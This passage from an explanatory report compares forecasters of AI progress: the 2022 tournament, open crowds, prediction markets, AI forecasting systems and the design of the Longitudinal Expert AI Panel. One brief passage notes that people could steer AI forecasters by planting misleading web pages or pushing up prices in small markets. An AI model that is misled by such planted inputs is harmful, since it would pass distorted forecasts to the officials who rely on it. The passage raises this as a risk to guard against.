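Combining forecasts helped here too. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, enough to move from the middle of the field to the top sixth. This gain was more than five times the largest gap between the groups of participants. On most of these subjects, an official would have gained far more by combining many people's answers than by finding out whether experts or superforecasters were better to ask. AI progress was an exception, because nearly everyone had guessed too low. There was weak evidence that the median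 beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend line.

### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust about 2100?

One purpose of the tournament was to find out whether people who forecast the next few years well hold different views about the next century. If the most accurate participants had also been the most worried, or the least, governments would have had a reason to give their views more weight. FRI divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

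Karger had expected something like this. He compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found few differences in their short-run forecasts. If a worried and an unworried forecaster both expect the same benchmark score in 2024, the actual score can't show which of them is right about 2100. The next year, FRI ran into the same problem when it searched for near-term cruxes.

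The finding means that nobody can yet use these scores to decide which side is right about extinction. It does not prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-term risk, because thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill imprecisely, and an imprecise measure makes any real correlation look weaker.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about AI progress than about its consequences, so the experts' greater accuracy on progress gives governments little reason to accept their higher forecasts of extinction from AI. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. When FRI asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, the experts gave a 25% chance and the superforecasters 2% to 3%.

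In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely or to change the world just as profoundly, would arrive by 2070. Their answers can be used to estimate how much of the disagreement about extinction came from different expectations of AI progress.

| Median probability of extinction by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
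|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, with no assumption about progress | 2% | 0.225% | 9 to 1 |
| If artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 to 1 |

(The top row covers only people who answered the later survey, so its figures are lower than the tournament's.) When both groups assumed the same progress, their estimates rose, but the experts' were still six times as high as the superforecasters'. These ratios are approximate because only about 20 experts answered and the second question was not explicitly limited to AI as the cause. Still, most of the gap seems to come from disagreement about what would happen after such systems arrived, including whether people could control them and whether governments would restrict them. Benchmark scores provide very little evidence about that.

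Reciprocal scoring was meant to offer an earlier sign of who was reliable, and the people who scored best gave lower estimates of risk. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers, the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of experts, it was 0.24%, although that group had only five people. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They belong to a small community whose members have often discussed forecasting together, so their advantage may show only that they know each other well.

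More evidence will come slowly. *Long range subjective probability* uses questions about national borders and which countries would have nuclear weapons, taken from Tetlock's early research. Experts answered them in 1988 and 1997, and the last could not be scored until 2022. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. In one of them, the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he has, the experts will again have been closer on the speed of AI progress, but the two groups could still disagree about whether AI will kill everyone.

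## Open crowds and AI forecasters on AI progress

Only four of the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament concerned AI. Open platforms have collected forecasts on many more AI questions, so their records are better evidence of how well outsiders can predict the field. Since 2026, people on these platforms have also faced serious competition from AI forecasters.

### From many forecasts to one

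Metaculus publishes a Community Prediction for each question, which *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describes as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If three people say 20% in March and two others say 60% in May, after some news, the plain median is 20%. If each May forecast counts double, the 60% forecasts hold four of the seven votes and the median becomes 60%, so people who have stopped paying attention can't hold the number down. Metaculus has also calculated a proprietary figure that takes forecasters' past accuracy into account. Hypermind, whose platform hosted Sell and colleagues' disease tournament, likewise gives more weight to people with good records.

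A prediction market combines forecasts through trading, without such a formula. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event occurs and costs 40 cents. A trader who thinks the event has a 55% chance expects to gain 15 cents per contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. She stops when the price reaches her estimate or her money runs out. Richer and more confident traders therefore move the price more, and people who are often wrong run out of money to trade.

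A prediction market's price is a poor guide to the probability of distant events. If the market pays no interest, a contract with a 90% chance of paying $1 in ten years is worth only about 61 cents today to someone who could earn 4% a year elsewhere. An official who read that price as a probability would underestimate the event's chances by about 29 percentage points.

### The forecasts of 2019 to 2023

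In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress, which ran on both Metaculus and Hypermind. The questions had horizons of six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked how well the Metaculus forecasts had done.

Prieto first checked the crowd's forecasts for bias. If a crowd is unbiased, the actual values should fall evenly across the percentiles of its forecasts, with about a tenth below the 10th percentile and half below the median. The results across all 69 questions fit this pattern, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of machine learning papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such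 as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that error.

These results might suggest that AI was improving quickly in tests while its effects on the world lagged behind. Prieto doubts that the questions can support this conclusion. One of them measured computing power by the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers posted in six months may depend mainly on conference dates. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

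The crowd wasn't very accurate either. On about 70% of the questions, it beat a forecast that spread probability evenly over the whole range, which is what someone with no information would submit. Its average logarithmic score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Higher scores are better, and the even spread scores zero. Having more forecasters made no difference in the range of 25 to 100 per question, and forecasts made about two years ahead were not clearly worse than those made less than a year ahead.

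A more carefully selected group had done better. In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus used a separate part of its site to put AI questions to a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. They averaged 1.766 on the 11 numerical questions that had resolved, and their forecasts showed no sign of bias. This is some evidence for choosing forecasters carefully, but the two groups answered different questions.

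Jacob Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind, which began in 2021, went worse. It offered $5,000 in prizes for each question, spread over four years. The questions covered the MATH and MMLU benchmarks and tests of recognising what happens in videos and of image recognition under deliberate interference. A year later the best score on MATH was 50.3%, far into the upper tail of what forecasters had thought possible. The poor results were partly due to the website, which limited how uncertain a forecast could be. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), one participant wrote that this limit might explain the miss on MMLU, but that 50.3% on MATH would very likely have been above their 95% value anyway.

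Steinhardt and AI experts he talked to had also expected slower progress, so for the second year he made his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with forecasts from Hypermind, Metaculus, and the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Sarma and colleagues noted that Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd did best. An open crowd therefore beat a panel of selected experts, but on only two questions, both of which depended on the same rapid improvement in language models.

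### What an open survey expected of 2025

By the start of 2025, some crowds had adjusted their forecasts to the pace of AI progress. The website AI Digest invited anyone to forecast that year's developments, and 421 people did. The table shows some of the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| | Starting point | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
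|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
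| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, apart from Cybench, where some expected companies to keep quiet about high scores that might alarm people. They did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory, although employment and security officials need those forecasts more than benchmark scores. They expected about half the actual revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure relied on old data for OpenAI. But even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. Epoch AI suggests that people had less good data for extrapolating such effects.

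Anyone could join, but the respondents were in effect another group of specialists, self-selected for their interest in fast progress. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, whereas the corresponding date in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers was 2047.

Crowds and expert panels have rarely answered the same question about AI at the same time, but the table shows three near matches. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the 5% figure. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (Good Judgment, 2026) gives the dates for ForecastBench, the test that compares AI systems with people.

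| Question | Crowd or generalists | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | AI Digest survey: 40% by the end of 2025 | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, August 2025: mostly below 32% by the end of 2026 | 40.7% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Top forecasters, summer 2026: 5% chance that year | AI researchers, December 2024: median date about 2054 | 2026 |
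| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Superforecasters: 2028; the public: 2033 | 2030 | Likely parity in July 2026 |

The panel's figure in the first row is approximate. Todd, a panel member, forecast 32% and was more optimistic than most of the others. The AI Digest respondents had less recent information and an earlier deadline, but they gave a higher figure and were almost exactly right. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters were closer than the experts, which reversed the 2022 results. However, some of the superforecasters expected an early AI win only because they thought the test favoured AI. Every group except the FrontierMath survey respondents expected AI to take longer than it did.

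A trend line predicted progress on ForecastBench more accurately than any of the groups did. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extended language models' past improvement in a straight line and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. That projection was for models with little extra software, and more elaborate systems reached parity about four months sooner.

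### The arrival of AI forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually one or more general language models inside a program that organises the research. The system made by the company Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

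In July 2026 Cassi AI's system led ForecastBench's main leaderboard for AI systems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Software writes half of the test's question types from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. The other questions come from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and more often concern one-off events. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on the data questions in May. In July Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions, the first named system to do so.

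"Likely parity" is a cautious description, because the data establish neither that the superforecasters were better nor that the two sides were equal. If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. The comparison also depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, because the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and today's AI systems answer different questions. That adjustment becomes less reliable every month.

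Metaculus runs a fresher comparison, called FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI systems, or bots, answer the same new questions. Metaculus picks the professionals for their records, and the bots for their results on other questions in the same season. In spring 2026 the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' answers. For each yes-or-no question, Metaculus compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened:

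Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave 70% to what happened and the bots gave 57%, the bots score about −20. The bots averaged roughly that in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their average rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. A score of −0.26 is like the bots giving 69.8% where the professionals gave 70%. Chance would easily produce such a gap between equal teams (p = 0.935).

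In the summer, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. Adding more bots made the AI team worse. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of the ten best bots. Human crowds do well partly because their members make different mistakes, whereas many bots run on the same few language models. The ten highest-placed bot makers who answered a survey in the spring were all using recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.

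In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete individually on about fifty questions a season. A bot came third in the spring. When Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) appeared in July, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer round. By 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026), and they finished first and second (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). With only about fifty questions and many bots competing, a bot could have won by luck, so the win alone doesn't show that the best bot was better than the best person. Together with the other two tests, though, it makes it hard to deny that the best bots and the best people are roughly equal on this kind of question.

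### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI systems have reached parity with superforecasters. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with superforecasters who worked largely alone in July 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams, debate and revise their forecasts, which the Good Judgment Project found to improve accuracy. Some superforecasters add that, with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually beat the superforecasters' score by luck.

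FutureEval answers much of this objection. Its professionals forecast as a team in 2026, on the same questions as the bots. It chooses the bot team by results on separate questions, so luck in the selection is less likely to inflate the team's score. The bots still tied with the professionals. But the professionals had only three days per question, while Good Judgment's teams follow events for months for their clients.

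Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come with the current market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line*, an analysis posted on a forecasting forum, compares 527 ForecastBench entrants with those prices. It finds that repeating the price would have been more accurate than 442 of them, and that none demonstrably beat it. Officials can look up market prices for free, so they need forecasters for questions that have no market. A good score on questions that come with a price is weak evidence of accuracy on those without one.

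The Financial Times tested an AI system on the US central bank's interest rate decisions since November 2024, in a test cited by Good Judgment. The system did about as well as the market, but reported relying heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting, they kept their forecast of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a 100% forecast beats a 92% forecast by only 0.0064 on the Brier score. If there had been no cut, the 100% forecast would have scored 0.1536 worse, enough to cancel 24 such gains. The lasting concern is that an AI system that follows the market will repeat the market's mistakes.

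Good Judgment's last objection is to the topics of ForecastBench's questions. It cites one about whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. The company takes its own topics from people who have decisions to make, and would like to see a contest that does the same. It hasn't found AI equal to superforecasters in its work for clients, but it describes that sample as small.

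### The questions nobody has tested

Officials often want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy, which is a conditional question. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the condition. Experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought AI had not yet caught up with top superforecasters on these questions, and a new test was under way.

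Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. If parliaments pass a safety law after AI accidents, for example, the law may appear to make accidents more likely. One remedy is to estimate future accidents with and without the law in a world that has just had a serious accident, then do the same for a world that hasn't. If the law still appears to make accidents more likely in both worlds, the earlier accident can't be the explanation. Each further yes-or-no factor doubles the number of cases, so ten factors produce 1,024. No panel of people would work through them all, but an AI system could at modest cost.

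It would still be hard to tell whether the answers were right. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the decision's effect. They can then check whether an AI forecaster predicted it. This test would show whether AI systems can tell a cause from a coincidence, though success in a game wouldn't guarantee success in predicting the effects of legislation.

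As with forecasts from the 2022 tournament, long-range forecasts cannot be checked for decades. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement suggests consistency, but all three could be wrong for the same reason.

Forecasters with good general records may do worst on AI progress. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests that they may have adapted to a period of fairly slow technological change. They also disagree with each other, so the view an official hears depends on which forecasters the official consults. Sempere's own group of successful forecasters, Samotsvety, expected AI to change the world much more than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament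 did. AI forecasters seem to have the same weakness, since leading AI systems as well as leading human forecasters gave the 5% forecast about mathematics.

### What cheap forecasts change

One AI forecaster consulted 212 sources and answered Alexander's question about infections in five minutes, for $8. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters would have needed weeks and tens of thousands of dollars. An open crowd costs less than such a team, at least in prizes. Metaculus offered $5,000 for its autumn 2026 Cup, or about $100 a question if the Cup has its usual fifty, though staff also have to write and judge the questions.

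| | Typical cost | Speed | Coverage | Main ways to distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open crowd | About $100 in prizes per question, plus staff | Days or weeks | Subjects that volunteers find interesting | Groups of like-minded people joining |
| Prediction market | Little for the reader | Minutes after news, if many people trade | Subjects that attract traders | Large trades; exploiting badly worded rules |
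| Hired panel | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars | Weeks | A few questions chosen by the client | Shared interests or beliefs among members |
| AI forecaster | A few dollars | Minutes | Almost anything | False web pages; distorted market prices |

Money gives traders a reason to be accurate, but also a reason to cheat. Alexander describes traders who profit from resolution rules that don't match the ordinary meaning of a question, and rare cases of people threatening journalists to suppress information that would make them lose a bet. An AI forecaster has no stake in the result, but it depends on what it finds online, so anyone who wants to influence a government could plant misleading pages or push up the price in a small market that the system consults. People will have more reason to do this once ministers rely on these systems.

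The low cost of AI forecasters matters even if they never become more accurate than people. For $8,000, the price of a modest human panel on one question, a ministry could ask AI forecasters a thousand questions. It could repeat them every month and investigate the forecasts that had changed. De Neufville, a superforecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

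Officials would then have far more probabilities than they could use. An AI forecaster can also give them the reasons they need behind those probabilities, and answer their questions for as long as they like. But someone still has to say which outcomes matter and which policies are realistic, and notice when a question measures the wrong thing, as the TOP500 questions did. That takes knowledge of the subject and of the decision, which forecasting contests don't test.

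Experts may also be needed to overrule AI forecasts about AI itself. Alexander asked the same two systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI down, with technical checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies are working for such a treaty, set the numbers aside, partly because AI experts have forecast AI better than superforecasters have. An official could reasonably do the same, but like Alexander she would find it hard to tell whether the forecast was flawed or she just disliked it.

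## How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel picks its experts and questions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the best-documented attempt to choose both experts and questions about AI with policymakers in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched it in June 2025 and plans to survey the same experts about once a month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and the results of its first three surveys.

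LEAP looks for "prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult", whereas AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at certain conferences. LEAP's approach suits an official who wants to know what her likely advisers think, and how much they disagree, before she hears from two or three of them. But prominent experts aren't necessarily accurate, and if governments tend to consult the wrong people, a representative sample of those people will be wrong too. FRI therefore puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

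### Who received an invitation

FRI built lists of experts in four communities. For computer science, it listed the 200 most cited authors of recent AI papers, 100 younger researchers with many citations for their career stage, and the lead authors of the papers that reviewers rated highest at two major conferences. The economics list consisted of highly cited researchers on technology and growth and members of a standing panel of well-known American economists. The industry list consisted of technical staff at heavily funded AI companies and contributors to the newest models from about 20 leading laboratories. For policy, FRI randomly chose up to five researchers from each of 62 think tanks or AI programmes within them.

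When too few people replied, FRI lengthened the lists.

| Community | Original list | Extended list | Took part | Share of extended list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 11% |
| **All** | **1,773** | **4,013** | **280** | **7%** |

FRI also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. It asked invitees to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which makes it harder for one circle of friends to fill the panel. These recommendations led to another 172 invitations.

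339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. FRI then sorted them by current job, so a much-cited academic who had moved to an AI company counted as industry. There were 119 policy experts, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. They are a prominent group. Ten of the computer scientists are among the 200 most cited authors in AI, 54 of the economists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

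The 7% response rate in the table is about half that of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but AI Impacts asked for about 15 minutes, once, while the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for a survey every month. People who agree to that are probably unusually interested in forecasting or in AI's effects. Some of them also drop out. FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered the second survey. By the eighth, in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both that survey and the first. Changes in individuals' views can be measured only among people who answer more than one survey, and the views of those who dropped out may have changed differently.

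The superforecasters were much more willing to join, and 60 of the 67 FRI invited did so. The 1,400 members of the public were mostly people who had worked hard in FRI's earlier studies. FRI weights their answers to match the American population by age, income, education, party and other characteristics, but these participants are probably still more diligent than the average citizen.

### What weighting can and cannot repair

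Effective altruists were over-represented among the experts in FRI's 2022 tournament, and again in this panel. People with ties to the movement made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. FRI defined these ties broadly, counting anyone whose employer had received funding connected to the movement and anyone whose work focused on AI safety or existential risk.

To correct the imbalance, FRI gives each of these experts less influence on the results. If it weighted by this characteristic alone, each affiliated expert would get a weight of 14/28 = 0.5, and everyone else a weight of 86/72 = 1.19. Suppose the affiliated experts give some event a 40% chance on average and the others give it 20%. Without weights, the panel's average is 0.28 × 40% + 0.72 × 20% = 25.6%. With weights, it is 0.14 × 40% + 0.86 × 20% = 22.8%.

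Staff of the top AI laboratories, by contrast, were underrepresented, making up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents, so each would need a weight of 2.25. FRI adjusts for both characteristics, and for age, experience, gender, education and continent, using raking, a method from opinion polling. Raking adjusts the weights to correct the balance on one characteristic, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them are close to their targets. In the first survey, this lowered the affiliated share to 12% and raised the laboratories' share to 16%.

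The weights made little difference to the expert forecasts. The typical change was zero, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations of the experts' answers. Overrepresentation of effective altruists, or of any other group FRI recorded, is therefore unlikely to explain the main results.

But weighting can correct only for recorded characteristics. Laboratory staff who join an outside panel may be less enthusiastic about their employers' plans than colleagues who ignore the invitation. If so, doubling their weight gives more influence to an unrepresentative minority. Weighting also cannot supply knowledge that panelists are not free to use. Several panelists skip questions on which they have inside information, so the panel loses their judgement on the questions where it might be best.

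The weights also make the respondents resemble FRI's original list, whose quality depends on how well FRI guessed whom policymakers consult. Murphy and colleagues say they believe the list closely matches those people, but they built it from citations, funding and job titles rather than from officials' accounts of whom they consult. Sixty percent of the people on the list live in North America and 14% in Asia, so a European or Indian minister might want a different panel.

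FRI also chose to give each of the four communities a quarter of the total weight, although policy experts were about a third of the respondents. Equal weighting is a judgment that no count of experts could show to be right. An employment minister could reasonably want the economists to count for more, and she can look at their answers separately.

### Where the questions come from

Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, which FRI sorts into five categories.

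| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What drives AI progress | Share of American electricity used for AI |
| Capabilities | What AI systems can do | Best score on the FrontierMath benchmark |
| Adoption | How much people use AI | Share of working hours in which people use generative AI |
| Impacts | Effects on society | Change in the number of white-collar jobs |
| Scenarios | Several outcomes bundled together | Slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030 |

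The categories roughly follow the path from investment to social effects. This helps an official see, for instance, whether experts who expect few job losses doubt that AI will improve or doubt that firms will use it.

Each survey has a theme. The first three dealt with general progress, science and adoption. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the fourth was about a single mechanism, the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Other surveys have covered robotics, security and major risks.

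FRI takes its ideas for questions from seven kinds of source: academic papers, technical and policy reports, forecasting platforms, the public writings of leading figures in AI, its own earlier research, its academic advisory board, and the panelists themselves. In the first survey, for example, FRI asked panelists to describe AI's main cognitive limitations in their own words. It grouped the answers into seven limitations, including false statements, shallow reasoning and poor long-term memory. In the second survey, it asked what share of the panel would still consider each one serious at the end of 2030. FRI did the same with barriers to adopting AI. Finding out what experts consider important this way takes less effort than the hour-long interviews of the conditional trees project.

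In its published method, FRI does not explain how it chooses among these ideas or rank the questions by their value to a policymaker. The advisory board helps supply questions, but the list of sources includes officials only through the policy reports they write. FRI could have had a small group of panelists score the candidate questions by their value of information, as it did in the conditional trees project, and then asked officials which answers would change a decision. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a question is in the survey because it is important or because somebody already publishes the data.

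Some questions also cover less than their names suggest. The one on white-collar employment covers six occupations: financial managers, human resources specialists, architects, lawyers, public relations specialists and software developers. Software developers hold more than a third of those jobs, so a slump in programming alone could make white-collar employment appear to fall sharply. The question on private investment in AI uses a published series that may leave out companies' internal research, data centres and much of the spending by publicly traded firms. Officials who don't know these definitions could misread either forecast.

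### What panelists see, and what they earn

FRI shows panelists background information and past figures along with the resolution criteria, because most forecasters do better if they know a number's current value. This saves busy panelists from looking things up and gives everyone the same facts, but any mistake in the material can mislead the whole panel.

For the question on working hours, panelists saw an estimate that people used generative AI during about 2% of those hours. A later version of the same research put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Someone who expected use to increase ninefold would have answered 18% based on the first estimate and 37% based on the later midpoint. In the question on manual jobs, FRI accidentally gave the 2024 total as 4.53 million instead of 4.18 million. The growth rate beside it, 2.67%, was correct, but anyone who calculated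 growth from the totals would have got 11%.

Experts receive $2,000 a year for answering every survey, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters receive half as much, and members of the public receive $8. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster 90 minutes, so experts earned about four times as much per hour. At these rates, the second survey cost about $59,000 in basic payments, or nearly $10,000 per question. The cost per question was more than a thousand times what Alexander paid an AI forecaster for one answer, although the panel's 277 experts also explained their answers in writing and will answer again.

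Unlike AI Impacts, FRI adds prizes for accurate forecasts and for well-argued explanations, which people and language models judge using criteria FRI keeps secret to stop panelists from gaming them. It scores probabilities with the Brier score and single estimates with the squared error. For quantile forecasts it uses a penalty that depends on the direction of the mistake. If a forecaster gives x as the value for quantile α, and the outcome is y, then:

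Penalty = α × (y − x) if the outcome is above x

Penalty = (1 − α) × (x − y) if the outcome is below x

If her 25% value is 20, an outcome of 30 gives her a penalty of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points, and an outcome of 10 gives her a penalty of 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points. Because the penalty is three times as large when the outcome is below her value as when it is equally far above, she does best by choosing a value that she thinks the outcome is three times as likely to be above as below.

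Like the Brier score, this rewards honest forecasts only if the prize money rises steadily with accuracy. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that if only the top few people win anything, a forecaster may do better by gambling on an extreme answer. They had not yet published the full rules for calculating prizes. As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy prizes can give forecasters little incentive on distant questions, such as those about 2040.

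### When the panel's own opinion is the answer

FRI prefers to resolve questions with published data, or with a few outside experts if the data never appear. Where no good data exist, it plans to ask the panelists for their best estimate of the true figure on the resolution date. It may also reward people for how their answers compare with other panelists' answers, as reciprocal scoring did in the 2022 tournament. These methods let FRI ask about things nobody measures. But when a question resolves by opinion, the answer depends partly on who gives the opinion, and this caused LEAP's best-known mistake.

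The first survey described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all such jobs of up to five days. In the rapid one, no freelance programmer can outperform it, and AI researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months. Each scenario also covers novels, music, robots and much else, and the full question is more than three pages long.

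FRI then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The 23% is a predicted share of votes, but Murphy and colleagues reported it as the average expert's estimate of the chance of the rapid scenario. The two can differ widely. If a pollster expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 90%.

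Three invented panelists show how far apart the two numbers can be. Each has a view about AI and about how the panel will vote, and answers with the share of votes she expects on average.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Votes for "rapid" if it happens | Votes for "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 20% | 90% | 5% | 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 5% = 22% |
| Dina | 5% | 60% | 20% | 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 20% = 22% |
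| Eva | 40% | 40% | 10% | 0.40 × 40% + 0.60 × 10% = 22% |

All three answer 22%, although Eva thinks rapid progress is eight times as likely as Dina does. A panelist's expected share is certain to equal their probability of rapid progress only if they expect everyone to vote for "rapid" if it happens and nobody to if it doesn't.

Carla's best answer depends on the scoring rule. With squared error, she should give the average, 22%. If the penalty were the distance between her answer and the result, she should say 5%, because she thinks there is an 80% chance that the share will be exactly 5%. Few people would work this out while reading three pages of scenarios. One superforecaster on the panel later said that he had given his probability of each scenario instead, and others probably did the same. As a result, readers can't recover the panel's real probabilities from the published averages.

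Critics pointed out the error online soon after publication and made two other complaints. The first was that panelists had to choose the closest match from three scenarios, so someone who expected AI to stall completely would still have to pick the slow one. The second was that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It included household robots that could load a dishwasher, which may have led people to treat a lot of progress as the minimum. A member of FRI's team replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If so, not everyone found it too ambitious, but this also suggests that panelists in 2030 may disagree about which scenario has happened.

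FRI corrected the paper and its online summary to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question, arguing that it needed something it could score and that the panel's collective verdict would be more reliable than any one person's. It also said that the error had no large effect on the paper's five main findings, which rest on many other questions. Both points are fair, but this question came closest to asking how likely very rapid progress was, and many readers would have looked at it first. The critics suggested asking panelists directly for their own probability, which can't be scored, and adding a separate, scorable question about how the panel would vote. This would take each panelist a minute or two.

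A later question avoided part of the problem because its answer is a probability. In the eighth survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, FRI asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. If FRI had asked the three invented panelists how likely it was that more than half would vote for "rapid", Carla would have said 20%, Dina 5% and Eva 0%. Carla's and Dina's answers would match their beliefs about AI, but Eva's would not, because she expects most of the panel to miss rapid progress even if it happens.

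The wording of scenarios still matters because the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has used scenarios in other questions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked about catastrophes and other harms under specific scenarios of AI progress, to estimate part of the extra risk from rapid progress. If panelists interpret the same scenario differently, their risk estimates will differ for that reason alone.

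### Disagreement between experts and doubt within each one

A median forecast tells an official nothing about how sure to be. The forecasts around it can spread out because each expert is unsure, or because the experts are sure of different things. LEAP measures both, using the 25%, 50% and 75% values that panelists give. FRI fits a smooth curve to each expert's three values, then combines all the curves into one distribution. Its variance, a standard measure of spread, splits exactly into two parts:

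Total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' average forecasts

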